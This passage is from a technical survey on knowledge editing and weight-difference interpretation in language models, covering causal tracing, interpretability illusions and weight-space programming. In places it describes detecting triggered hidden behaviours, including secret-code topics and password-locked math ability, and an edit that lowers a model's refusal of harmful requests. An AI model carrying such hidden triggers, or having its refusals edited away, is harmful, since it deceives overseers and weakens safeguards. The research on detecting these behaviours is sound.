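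None of these tests used a fixed set of six well-chosen matrices. HiEdit picks layer 13 for almost nine edits in ten, so a fixed set of the matrices it picks most often might do nearly as well. Without that comparison, the scores show that some matrices are better to edit than others, but not that each fact has its own best set.

HiEdit also doesn't determine how many matrices an edit needs, since $K$ is fixed in advance. In tests, a small $K$ preserved the model's other abilities better, but fewer edits succeeded.

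### Models that put a weight change into words

A map of weight changes shows where an edit changed the model but not what the model learned from it. Several groups have trained language models to describe what a model has learned from its weight changes, mostly after ordinary fine-tuning.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as answering a question about how a fine-tuned model differs from the original, given both models. Its method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), trains a LoRA adapter, a set of small low-rank matrices added to a model's weights. Adding the adapter to the fine-tuned model is meant to make that model describe how fine-tuning changed it. The training data are easy to make because one can choose a description first and then fine-tune a model to fit it.

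In the first test, each weight change made the model bring up a hidden topic, but only if the user's message began with a secret code. Given its code, one model talked about basketball when asked whether language models are smart. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 such changes, each with its own topic, and kept 100 for testing. They asked each model, without giving the code, what topic it had been trained on, and a language model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

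DIT's average score was 4.76. The fine-tuned model's own answers, when it was asked directly without the adapter, scored 1.21, and guesses based on its answers to 20 ordinary questions about other things scored 1.38. The guesses were about as good as DIT's answers only when the questions included the secret code. DIT also did well when an invisible character replaced the code. None of its training examples had used such a character, so DIT hadn't just learned to recognize one kind of trigger.

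A second test used models fine-tuned on 100 invented news stories that shared an underlying headline but never stated it. DIT recovered the headline better than summarizing a story the fine-tuned model had written. But each adapter had learned to fill in only one kind of description, so an adapter trained on hidden topics was essentially useless for headlines, and vice versa.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) uses a similar adapter but trains it on models with more varied behaviors, including 28 models that answer math questions correctly only when given a password. The training also uses pairs that contrast the correct description with a description of an unrelated behavior, which should discourage plausible but wrong answers.

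### Imprint Reader

Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, set a harder task. They train a whole copy of Qwen3-14B, the Reader, to describe a change $\Delta\theta_k$ to the original model's weights. The training program adds the change to the Reader's weights $\theta_R$, asks a general question $m$ and computes the loss for the right description $k$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(k \mid m,\, \theta_R + \Delta\theta_k).$$

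It then removes the change and adjusts only the Reader. The question, such as "summarize the knowledge change you just experienced", gives no hint of the content.

Each weight change teaches the model either one fact, usually from a difficult science or general knowledge test, or one behavior. Chen and colleagues used 8,592 changes of each kind for training and 100 of each for testing. They kept a fact only if the model couldn't answer questions about it before the change but could afterward, so a wrong description can't be due to a failed change.

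Chen and colleagues criticize the earlier methods for producing false descriptions when a weight change contains no information. In a quarter of their training examples, the weight change is therefore empty or random noise, and the Reader is trained to answer that it finds nothing. The training loss on these examples fell quickly, but they don't report how often the finished Reader still produces a false description. Random noise may also be easy to distinguish from the weight changes that real training produces. A model fine-tuned on meaningless text would be a harder control.

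The Reader wrote 100 descriptions of each test change, and another language model checked whether any of them stated the whole fact or behavior correctly. At least one did for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviors. Even these low figures overstate how well the Reader explains a change, because someone who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which of the 100 descriptions is right. If each description of a fact had a 1% chance of being right, at least one of 100 would be right 63% of the time.

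DIT's high scores come from an easier test, in which the description was always a single topic and partly correct answers earned partial credit. Together, the two results suggest that a model can learn to read a weight change when the kind of content is known in advance, but mostly fails otherwise.

A swap test shows that the Reader uses some information about the particular weight change. Chen and colleagues kept the question and the correct description the same and measured the loss with different changes. The matching change lowered the loss by 0.223 per token compared with no change. A change for another item of the same type lowered it by 0.097, perhaps because any real change makes the Reader more likely to produce a description. The remaining 0.126 is specific to the matching change. Over a 20-token description, it makes the correct text about 12 times as probable. This is a clear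 effect, but often not enough for the Reader to write that text unprompted.

### From a description back to the weights

Chen and colleagues also run the Reader in the opposite direction, in a method called MetaEdit. They write a description of a desired change, such as having learned to refuse unsafe requests, and compute how the Reader's weights would have to move to make that description more probable. Because the Reader started as a copy of Qwen3-14B, they can use the same directions to change the original model. Like KnowledgeEditor, MetaEdit goes from text to a weight change, but it needs no example edits.

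One test used these gradients to select 0.5% of the rows in the original model's weight matrices and set them to zero. The model had refused 57.9% of 1,253 harmful requests. Zeroing the rows selected to strengthen refusal raised this to 64.1%, and zeroing those selected to weaken it lowered it to 55.4%. Gradients from the original model didn't produce this separation, so the Reader's training had added something useful. However, the decrease was only about 31 requests, and the test identified refusals by searching for typical phrases.

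In another test, a small weight change based on a description of careful tool use raised the model's score on BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, from 41.7% to 44.6%, while putting the description in the prompt gave 42.8%. Readers may therefore be useful for changing a model even though their descriptions are unreliable.

### What the two readings explain

A trained reader and an editor's map provide different information. After the Boris Johnson edit, a good reader would report that the model now names him as the British prime minister, and it could do so without any information about how the original network had arrived at "Theresa May". The map doesn't show that the edit concerned prime ministers and might look the same after an edit about cars, but De Cao and colleagues take it as a clue to which components produced the old answer.

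The two also differ in how easy they are to check. Whoever makes a weight change for a reader to describe knows what it was meant to teach, so the right answer is available from the start. Goel and colleagues give this as a main reason for choosing the task. The map has no known right answer to check against, because nobody knows in advance which components of BART or Llama-3-8B produce a particular fact. Checking it requires separate evidence from the unedited network.

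## Testing whether the explanation is true

An editor can change a model's answer by changing weights that didn't produce the old answer. A transformer's blocks add their outputs to a running total, so a new contribution from one block can outweigh an old one from another. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the edited weights had produced the old answer.

Suppose two components, A and B, add to a single score. The network outputs "Theresa May" if the score is positive and "Boris Johnson" if it is negative. Each component contributes its weight times its key. A has a key of 1 and a weight of 3. B has a key of 2 and a weight of 0, so it contributes nothing.

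An edit has to lower the score from 3 to −2. The gradient for each weight is proportional to its key, so a gradient step changes B's weight twice as much as A's. Lowering A's weight by 1 and B's by 2 brings the score to −2.

| Network | A's contribution | B's contribution | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0 | 3 | Theresa May |
| Original, B switched off | 3 | 0 | 3 | Theresa May |
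| Original, A switched off | 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| Edited | 2 | −4 | −2 | Boris Johnson |
| Edited, B switched off | 2 | 0 | 2 | Theresa May |

A map of this edit would show two thirds of the change in B, although B did not contribute to the old answer. The edit mostly added a new way to produce a new answer, and A still pushes the model toward "Theresa May".

Penalizing side effects during an editor's training doesn't solve this problem. The penalty trains the editor to use components whose keys distinguish the edited question from others, and B's key might do that very well even if B contributes nothing to the answer.

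Something similar seems to happen in real models. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) examines ROME and MEMIT edits, such as one that changes an answer from radium to krypton. The edited MLP weights produce an amplified signal, and later layers attend disproportionately to it. This keeps the old fact from reaching the output, but the MLP pathways still encode it.

### Causal tracing

To find out where the old answer came from, one has to examine the unedited network. Causal tracing, the method that ROME's designers used to choose a layer, does this in three runs:

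1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and store its internal vectors. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors that represent the words "Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the stored vectors for one token at a few neighboring layers. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, those vectors carry information about the fact.

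Let $s$ be the subject, $r$ the rest of the prompt, $o$ the right answer and $v_{t,\ell}$ the restored vectors at token $t$ and layer $\ell$. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\frac{p(o \mid s_{noise}, r, v_{t,\ell}) - p(o \mid s_{noise}, r)}{p(o \mid s, r) - p(o \mid s_{noise}, r)}.$$

If restoring some vectors raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.4, their tracing effect would be 0.43.

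### Do edits work best where tracing finds the fact?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the two on GPT-J. They used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completed correctly, so there was something to locate in each case. To measure a layer's tracing effect, they restored the outputs of five neighboring MLP layers at a time and took the largest effect over all tokens.

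They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers, from the first to the 28th and last. Their measure of success was the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\frac{p_{\tilde W}(o_{new} \mid s, r) - p_W(o_{new} \mid s, r)}{1 - p_W(o_{new} \mid s, r)}.$$

If edits worked by replacing the stored fact, they should succeed more often where the tracing effect is large. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but the edits worked anyway. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

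Hase and colleagues also calculated that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect 1.6%, and both together 94.8%.

These percentages probably exaggerate the contrast. Almost all edits succeeded at every layer except the last, so failures at that layer may account for most of the variation that the choice of layer explains, and tracing had little variation left to predict. But the conclusion also held for paraphrases and for side effects on similar subjects, as well as on zsRE, on a second model (GPT2-XL) and with a second localization method, so a ceiling on one score can't be the whole explanation.

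Adding a false fact may be the wrong kind of edit for this test, so Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, for example by making "Spain" less probable as the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, and reinforcing facts the model already had. Tracing still predicted almost nothing about how well these edits worked, although knowing where a fact is should help with both. The relationship was strongest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is nearly the situation that tracing creates. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer alone.

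They suggest this is because an edit at one layer can override information from other layers: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Alternatively, tracing may give the wrong location, because it shows where information about a fact passes through the network, which may not be where the weights store it. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing address different questions, so a successful edit may not confirm a location found by tracing.

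The best layer for editing may also depend little on the individual fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that a majority of facts, though diverse, share the same best layer. HiEdit may therefore tend to select layer 13 because almost anything is easy to write there.

Hase and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of constrained fine-tuning, none of which is a trained editor. Their result on edit success probably still applies to MEND. For a single token, MEND makes the same kind of rank-one change as ROME, and if edits succeed at nearly every layer, training an editor for success does little to favor the layer that produced the old answer.

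*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* supports this for a trained editor. Edit success was 94.8% in the last three layers, 95.2% in layers picked by causal tracing and 96.0% in the layers chosen by the paper's own method. But the traced layers did better than the last three on related questions, so the choice of layer may matter more for an edit's consequences than for its success.

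The result's implications for KnowledgeEditor are less clear, because that editor spreads each change over all the matrices and mainly uses attention, whereas Hase and colleagues edited only MLPs, in one or five layers at a time.

### The new answer may need different layers

Researchers use causal tracing to look for the parts of a model that matter for the old answer, but an edit has to make the model give a new one. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, compared how the two answers develop inside LLaMA-7B. They ran 10,000 prompts, used the model's output layer to turn the vectors at every layer into token probabilities, and recorded the rank and probability of each answer's first token.

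| Where in the network | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low layers, last token of the subject | Rises in rank | Hardly rises |
| Middle layers, where the model predicts the answer | Rises sharply | Also rises sharply |
| First of the high layers, same position | Becomes more probable | Falls in rank |

In the middle layers, attention seems to retrieve every answer that fits the question. For a prompt about who won the World Cup, for example, both France and Argentina become more likely. Shi and colleagues conclude that an edit should change the low and high layers and can leave the middle ones unchanged. Their method, JEEP, does this and had the best results in all their tests on GPT-J and LLaMA-7B, with up to 10,000 edits.

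The middle layers help produce the old answer, but an efficient editor might not change them, and a map of its edits would then leave them out. The map might instead show where the new answer lacked support.

The readings from the low layers are the least certain part of this evidence, because the output layer was trained on vectors from the top of the network and may decode those from lower layers incorrectly. JEEP has no trained editor, but the difference between the two answers comes from the unedited network and would be the same for any editor.

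### Directions that matter only when someone changes them

Some interpretability methods change a model's internal vectors along only one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that copying a vector's component along that direction from one prompt to another can transfer the answer even when the direction doesn't represent the fact.

Suppose a vector inside an MLP has two entries. It is $(0,0)$ for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and $(2,0)$ for one about the Colosseum. The next matrix multiplies the first entry by zero. A positive second entry would push the output towards "Rome", but the second entry is zero for both prompts, so this MLP doesn't help the model tell the two buildings apart.

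Copying the whole vector from the Colosseum prompt to the Eiffel Tower prompt gives $(2,0)$, which doesn't affect the output. Copying only the part along the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

$$(0,0) + (\sqrt{2} - 0)\,\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (1,1).$$

The second entry is now 1, and the model may answer "Rome". The patch activated a normally dormant pathway, using a difference that otherwise doesn't affect the network's output.

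Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Patching along the direction in one MLP reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the next matrix maps to zero, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the MLP's whole vector slightly increased the preference. They still found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices.

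The same pattern appeared with facts in GPT2-XL. Patching along a single direction often made the model give another subject's answer, but removing the ignored part of the direction or patching the whole vector eliminated the effect.

These patches are closely related to weight edits. If $W$ is the next matrix and $x$ its input, then removing the part of $x$ along $v$ has the same effect as a rank-one change to $W$:

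$$W\big(x - v\,(v^{\top}x)\big) = \big(W - Wv\,v^{\top}\big)x.$$

Makelov and colleagues could often approximate ROME's edits this way when they allowed $v$ to have any length. They argue that rank-one edits can therefore activate dormant pathways in layers that have nothing to do with the fact, which would explain why ROME works in layers where tracing doesn't find the fact. The same could happen with MEND's rank-one changes. This argument shows that such edits are possible, but not how many of an editor's actual edits work this way.

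In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also argue that the illusions found in practice are artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

The original paper includes a direction that passes the paper's own test. The direction lies in the running total between GPT-2's blocks, which no contribution from an earlier block can bypass. Patching along it reversed the model's preference between the two names, with or without the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads ignore. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how common the illusion is and how to define it.

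### Random attention heads

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found that the right location in Alpaca-7B stood out less clearly when the best possible edit was made at each location. This answers a possible objection to ROME and similar methods, which is that they don't make the best possible edits and that the right location might stand out more clearly if they did.

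The behavior in the study is truthfulness on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The model has 1,024 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. For each head, an earlier method trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true answers from false ones using the head's output. It then picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and shifts their outputs towards the average for true answers.

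With this simple shift, the 16 chosen heads worked much better than random sets of 16. This looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple shift with a small rank-one change at the same heads, optimized to make true answers more probable relative to false ones. The edited model was about as truthful and informative as one in which they had optimized all the heads. But optimized edits at 16 random heads were often just as good, even though the same random heads had done badly with the simple shift.

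Sixteen heads may be enough to produce almost any behavior, so the researchers also tested single heads. They chose 24 at random and found five for which editing that head alone worked as well as optimizing all the heads. None of the five had an accurate probe. If that proportion held across the whole model, more than 200 heads would each be enough on their own, but a sample of 24 gives only a rough estimate.

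This study didn't use a trained editor either. Wang and Veitch used hundreds of questions to optimize one lasting change to a broad behavior. A trained editor has to change a single answer from a single request without changing the others, and fewer locations in the network may be suitable for that.

The finding about optimization is still a warning for trained editors, which are heavily optimized. As an editor gets better at making edits work, their success depends less on where they are made. The random-layer tests that Wang and colleagues ran on HiEdit are consistent with this, since randomly chosen matrices came close to HiEdit's choice on edit success but fell well short on locality. With trained editors, side effects may therefore be better evidence about location than edit success is.

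### Faults of trained editors

A trained editor's design and training can also make its map misleading. For example, someone usually decides in advance which layers the editor may change. MEND can edit only the layers its user selects, and HiEdit chooses among 12 matrices. If the old answer came from elsewhere in the network, the editor would still learn to make its edits in the layers it can change, and the resulting map would look just as orderly.

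KnowledgeEditor avoids this because it can change almost every matrix, but an editor with that much freedom may still tend toward certain edits. Some evidence for this comes from weight-space programming, in which a general-purpose language model reads and changes another network's weights without gradient descent. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Takehi and colleagues at MIT introduced the term in a blog post on 2 November 2026.

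Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, let language models edit image classifiers, for example to make a classifier assign one species of bird to another class. The language models could change any weight. In a first trial, more than 90% of the weights that Claude Opus changed were in the final classification layer, and later experiments confirmed this preference. The final layer is convenient to edit because a change there can override whatever the earlier layers compute, so these edits don't show that the network recognizes the bird in that layer. The editing tools may also have encouraged the preference, since a single call could rewrite the entire final layer but only a small part of the rest of the network.

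A second fault is that the map may reflect the sizes of the gradients. MEND starts from the gradient, and KnowledgeEditor multiplies the gradient by a mask. As the example with A and B shows, a component that contributed nothing can have a large gradient. The gradient $\delta u^{\top}$ contains the layer's key and value gradient but not its weights, so it doesn't directly measure what those weights were doing before the edit.

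The third is that the editor can add knowledge of its own. In the extreme case, the target network's weights all start at zero, so everything it can do after the edit comes from the editor. Takehi and colleagues had a language model write game-playing networks this way, and they played better than networks trained in the usual way. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a similar test, in which models write the weights for three simple games in a single reply.

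It is harder to notice when the target network already has the knowledge. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had four frontier models edit Qwen2.5-0.5B so that it would do simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. With 16 examples in the prompt, the unedited model already named 96.5% of the capitals correctly, so it had most of these facts.

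In one test, the editor, Gemini 4 Argon, received the test questions about capitals without their answers. It filled in the answers from its own knowledge, and the edited model, Qwen2.5, then got all of these questions right but only 16.7% of other capitals. The editor had written the answers into the weights one by one instead of giving Qwen2.5 access to the capitals it already knew, so those weights are not where Qwen2.5 stores capitals.

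The edits also relied on the editor's knowledge when the editor had 16 correct examples. In about half of the runs, the editor added examples of its own. When Skianis and Likas allowed only the 16 supplied examples, GPT-6 Astra's average score fell from 92.6% to 81.0%, below all four gradient-based methods in the comparison.

Edits can also make a model do a task in a new way. On Llama-3.2-1B, edits for doubling a number and for adding 7 to it both reached 100% accuracy, while the unedited model with examples in the prompt reached 83.4% and 80.6%. The edits and the examples shifted the model's internal vectors in almost unrelated directions, with cosine similarities of 0.01 and 0.00, so the edits had probably added a new way of calculating the answer.

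Results with language models as editors vary a lot with the task. In *WeightBench*, a benchmark by Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), frontier models could read small networks but couldn't yet repair language models.

Language models that only read weights also rely on outside knowledge. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text. The model correctly named CIFAR-10 as the training data for two networks, but it also named CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on pictures of fast food.

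Two further tests show how much of this was guesswork. When Ahmed scrambled the weights so that the network did no better than chance, the model still guessed CIFAR-10, though with 45% confidence instead of 90%. When he changed the order of the network's outputs, the model correctly found which four outputs belonged together, but it gave them the names they would have had in CIFAR-10's usual order, and all four names were wrong. Most of these results come from single runs, so they are better evidence that this kind of error occurs than of how often it occurs.

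A trained editor has much less outside knowledge than a frontier language model, but it can learn answers from its training data, as the enlarged version of PropMEND seems to have done.

### Restricting what the editor can add

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) had the same concern about *HyperDAS*, a hypernetwork they trained to interpret a model. HyperDAS receives a description of a concept, such as "the country of a city", and two texts, such as "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris". It chooses a token in each text and a set of directions in the model's internal vectors, then copies the part of the vector along those directions from "Paris" to "Vienna". If the model then continues "Vienna is in" with "France", the hypernetwork may have found where the model represents the country.

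Having to copy values from the model's own processing of another text gives the hypernetwork much less freedom than a trained editor has. It can still succeed without finding the concept. For example, it could check whether the question is about the attribute to be changed and copy something useful only if it is. Sun and colleagues prevent this by hiding the relevant part of the text from the hypernetwork. They also use a training penalty and a stricter rule during testing to make the hypernetwork match tokens one to one.

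The rule matters because a high score alone didn't show whether a solution was sound. Three versions of HyperDAS, trained with different penalties, all scored about 94% when they could blend several tokens. Only the version with a moderate penalty still worked when each token had to match exactly one other.

A further check requires HyperDAS to locate the concept in the same way in both texts. If it has found the right place, both reading and changing the country there should work. On Llama3-8B, this requirement lowered the average score from 84.7 to 76.9, barely above the 76.0 of an older method that always uses a city's last token. For a single hypernetwork trained on all kinds of subject, the score fell from 80.7 to 54.8. The requirement may make training harder, but some of the original advantage could also have come from the freedom to treat the two texts differently, rather than from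 finding the concept.

### What edits can still show

A successful edit proves that a component can control a behavior. That may be enough for someone who wants to repair or steer a model. Wang and Veitch accept localization in this sense but point out that it is true by definition. Someone who wants to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads, for example, would also need to know that the model can't be truthful or untruthful without them.

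Comparing edits at different locations provides more information than a single successful edit. In Wang and Veitch's test, edits to 19 of the 24 single heads didn't match the full edit, so the choice of head mattered. MALMEN's edits to BERT worked in the second matrix of each MLP but did no better than guessing in the first. Such a failure doesn't prove that a location can't be edited successfully, because the optimization may have missed an edit that would have worked.

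One can also apply only part of a weight change to see which part produces the effect. Skianis and Likas did this with 47 edits in which they found a readable pattern. In 37 of them, the readable part alone kept at least 90% of the accuracy. In five others, the pattern was present, but other changes produced the result.

*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) applies the same idea to MEMIT, whose edits had the side effect named in the title. No single layer's changes were enough to cause the full effect, and leaving out any one layer didn't prevent it. The largest part of a weight change is therefore not always the part that causes the effect. This method can explain how an edit works, but not how the network produced its old answer.

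Testing the explanation requires an experiment on the unedited network, such as switching off the components that the editor changed most. If those components produced the old answer, it should disappear, as it does when A is switched off in the example. Switching off components of similar size that the editor did not change should affect the answer less. One could also repeat Hase and colleagues' comparison using a trained editor, to check whether the editor changes a layer more for facts that tracing locates in that layer. The KnowledgeEditor and HiEdit papers report neither test.

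### Controls for an editor's map

Five controls would help show whether a map describes the target network or the editor. Researchers have at least partly run some of them on trained editors.

- Edit randomly chosen matrices, as many as the editor would choose. If they work equally well, the editor's choice says nothing about where the fact is. If the editor's choice works better, location matters for editing, but the chosen matrices may just be convenient places to write. HiEdit's choice did beat random ones, though only within its 12 candidates.

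- Let the editor change every layer, including attention. If it still concentrates on the same matrices as before, the earlier restriction didn't create the pattern. If it moves elsewhere, the first map mostly reflected what its designers allowed. KnowledgeEditor meets this condition on BERT and BART, except for the embeddings, but Mitchell and colleagues restricted it to a few MLPs when they tested it on larger models.

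- Train several editors from different random starting points. If their maps disagree, the map describes an individual editor and not the network. If they agree, the cause could be the target network or the design that the editors share, so it would help to include a second design. De Cao and colleagues came closest to this with their two versions of KnowledgeEditor, which had similar maps but differed in their training data as well as in their random start.

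- Compare the map with the plain gradient and with fine-tuning. If they match, the editor has added nothing to what back-propagation already shows. If they differ, the editor has learned something, but it may have learned how to avoid side effects and not where the fact is. This is the control with the best coverage, since De Cao and colleagues compared the maps directly and the HiEdit experiments included a choice of layers by gradient size.

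- Make the same edits to a network that doesn't have the fact. If the map stays the same, it can't be showing where the old fact was. If it changes, the old fact probably influenced the editor's choice. Training a second large network without certain facts is expensive, but edits about invented people would be a cheap substitute, because no network has an old answer about them to replace. Makelov and colleagues' random matrices and Ahmed's scrambled weights served this purpose for other methods. The papers on KnowledgeEditor, MEND, MALMEN and HiEdit don't report such a test.
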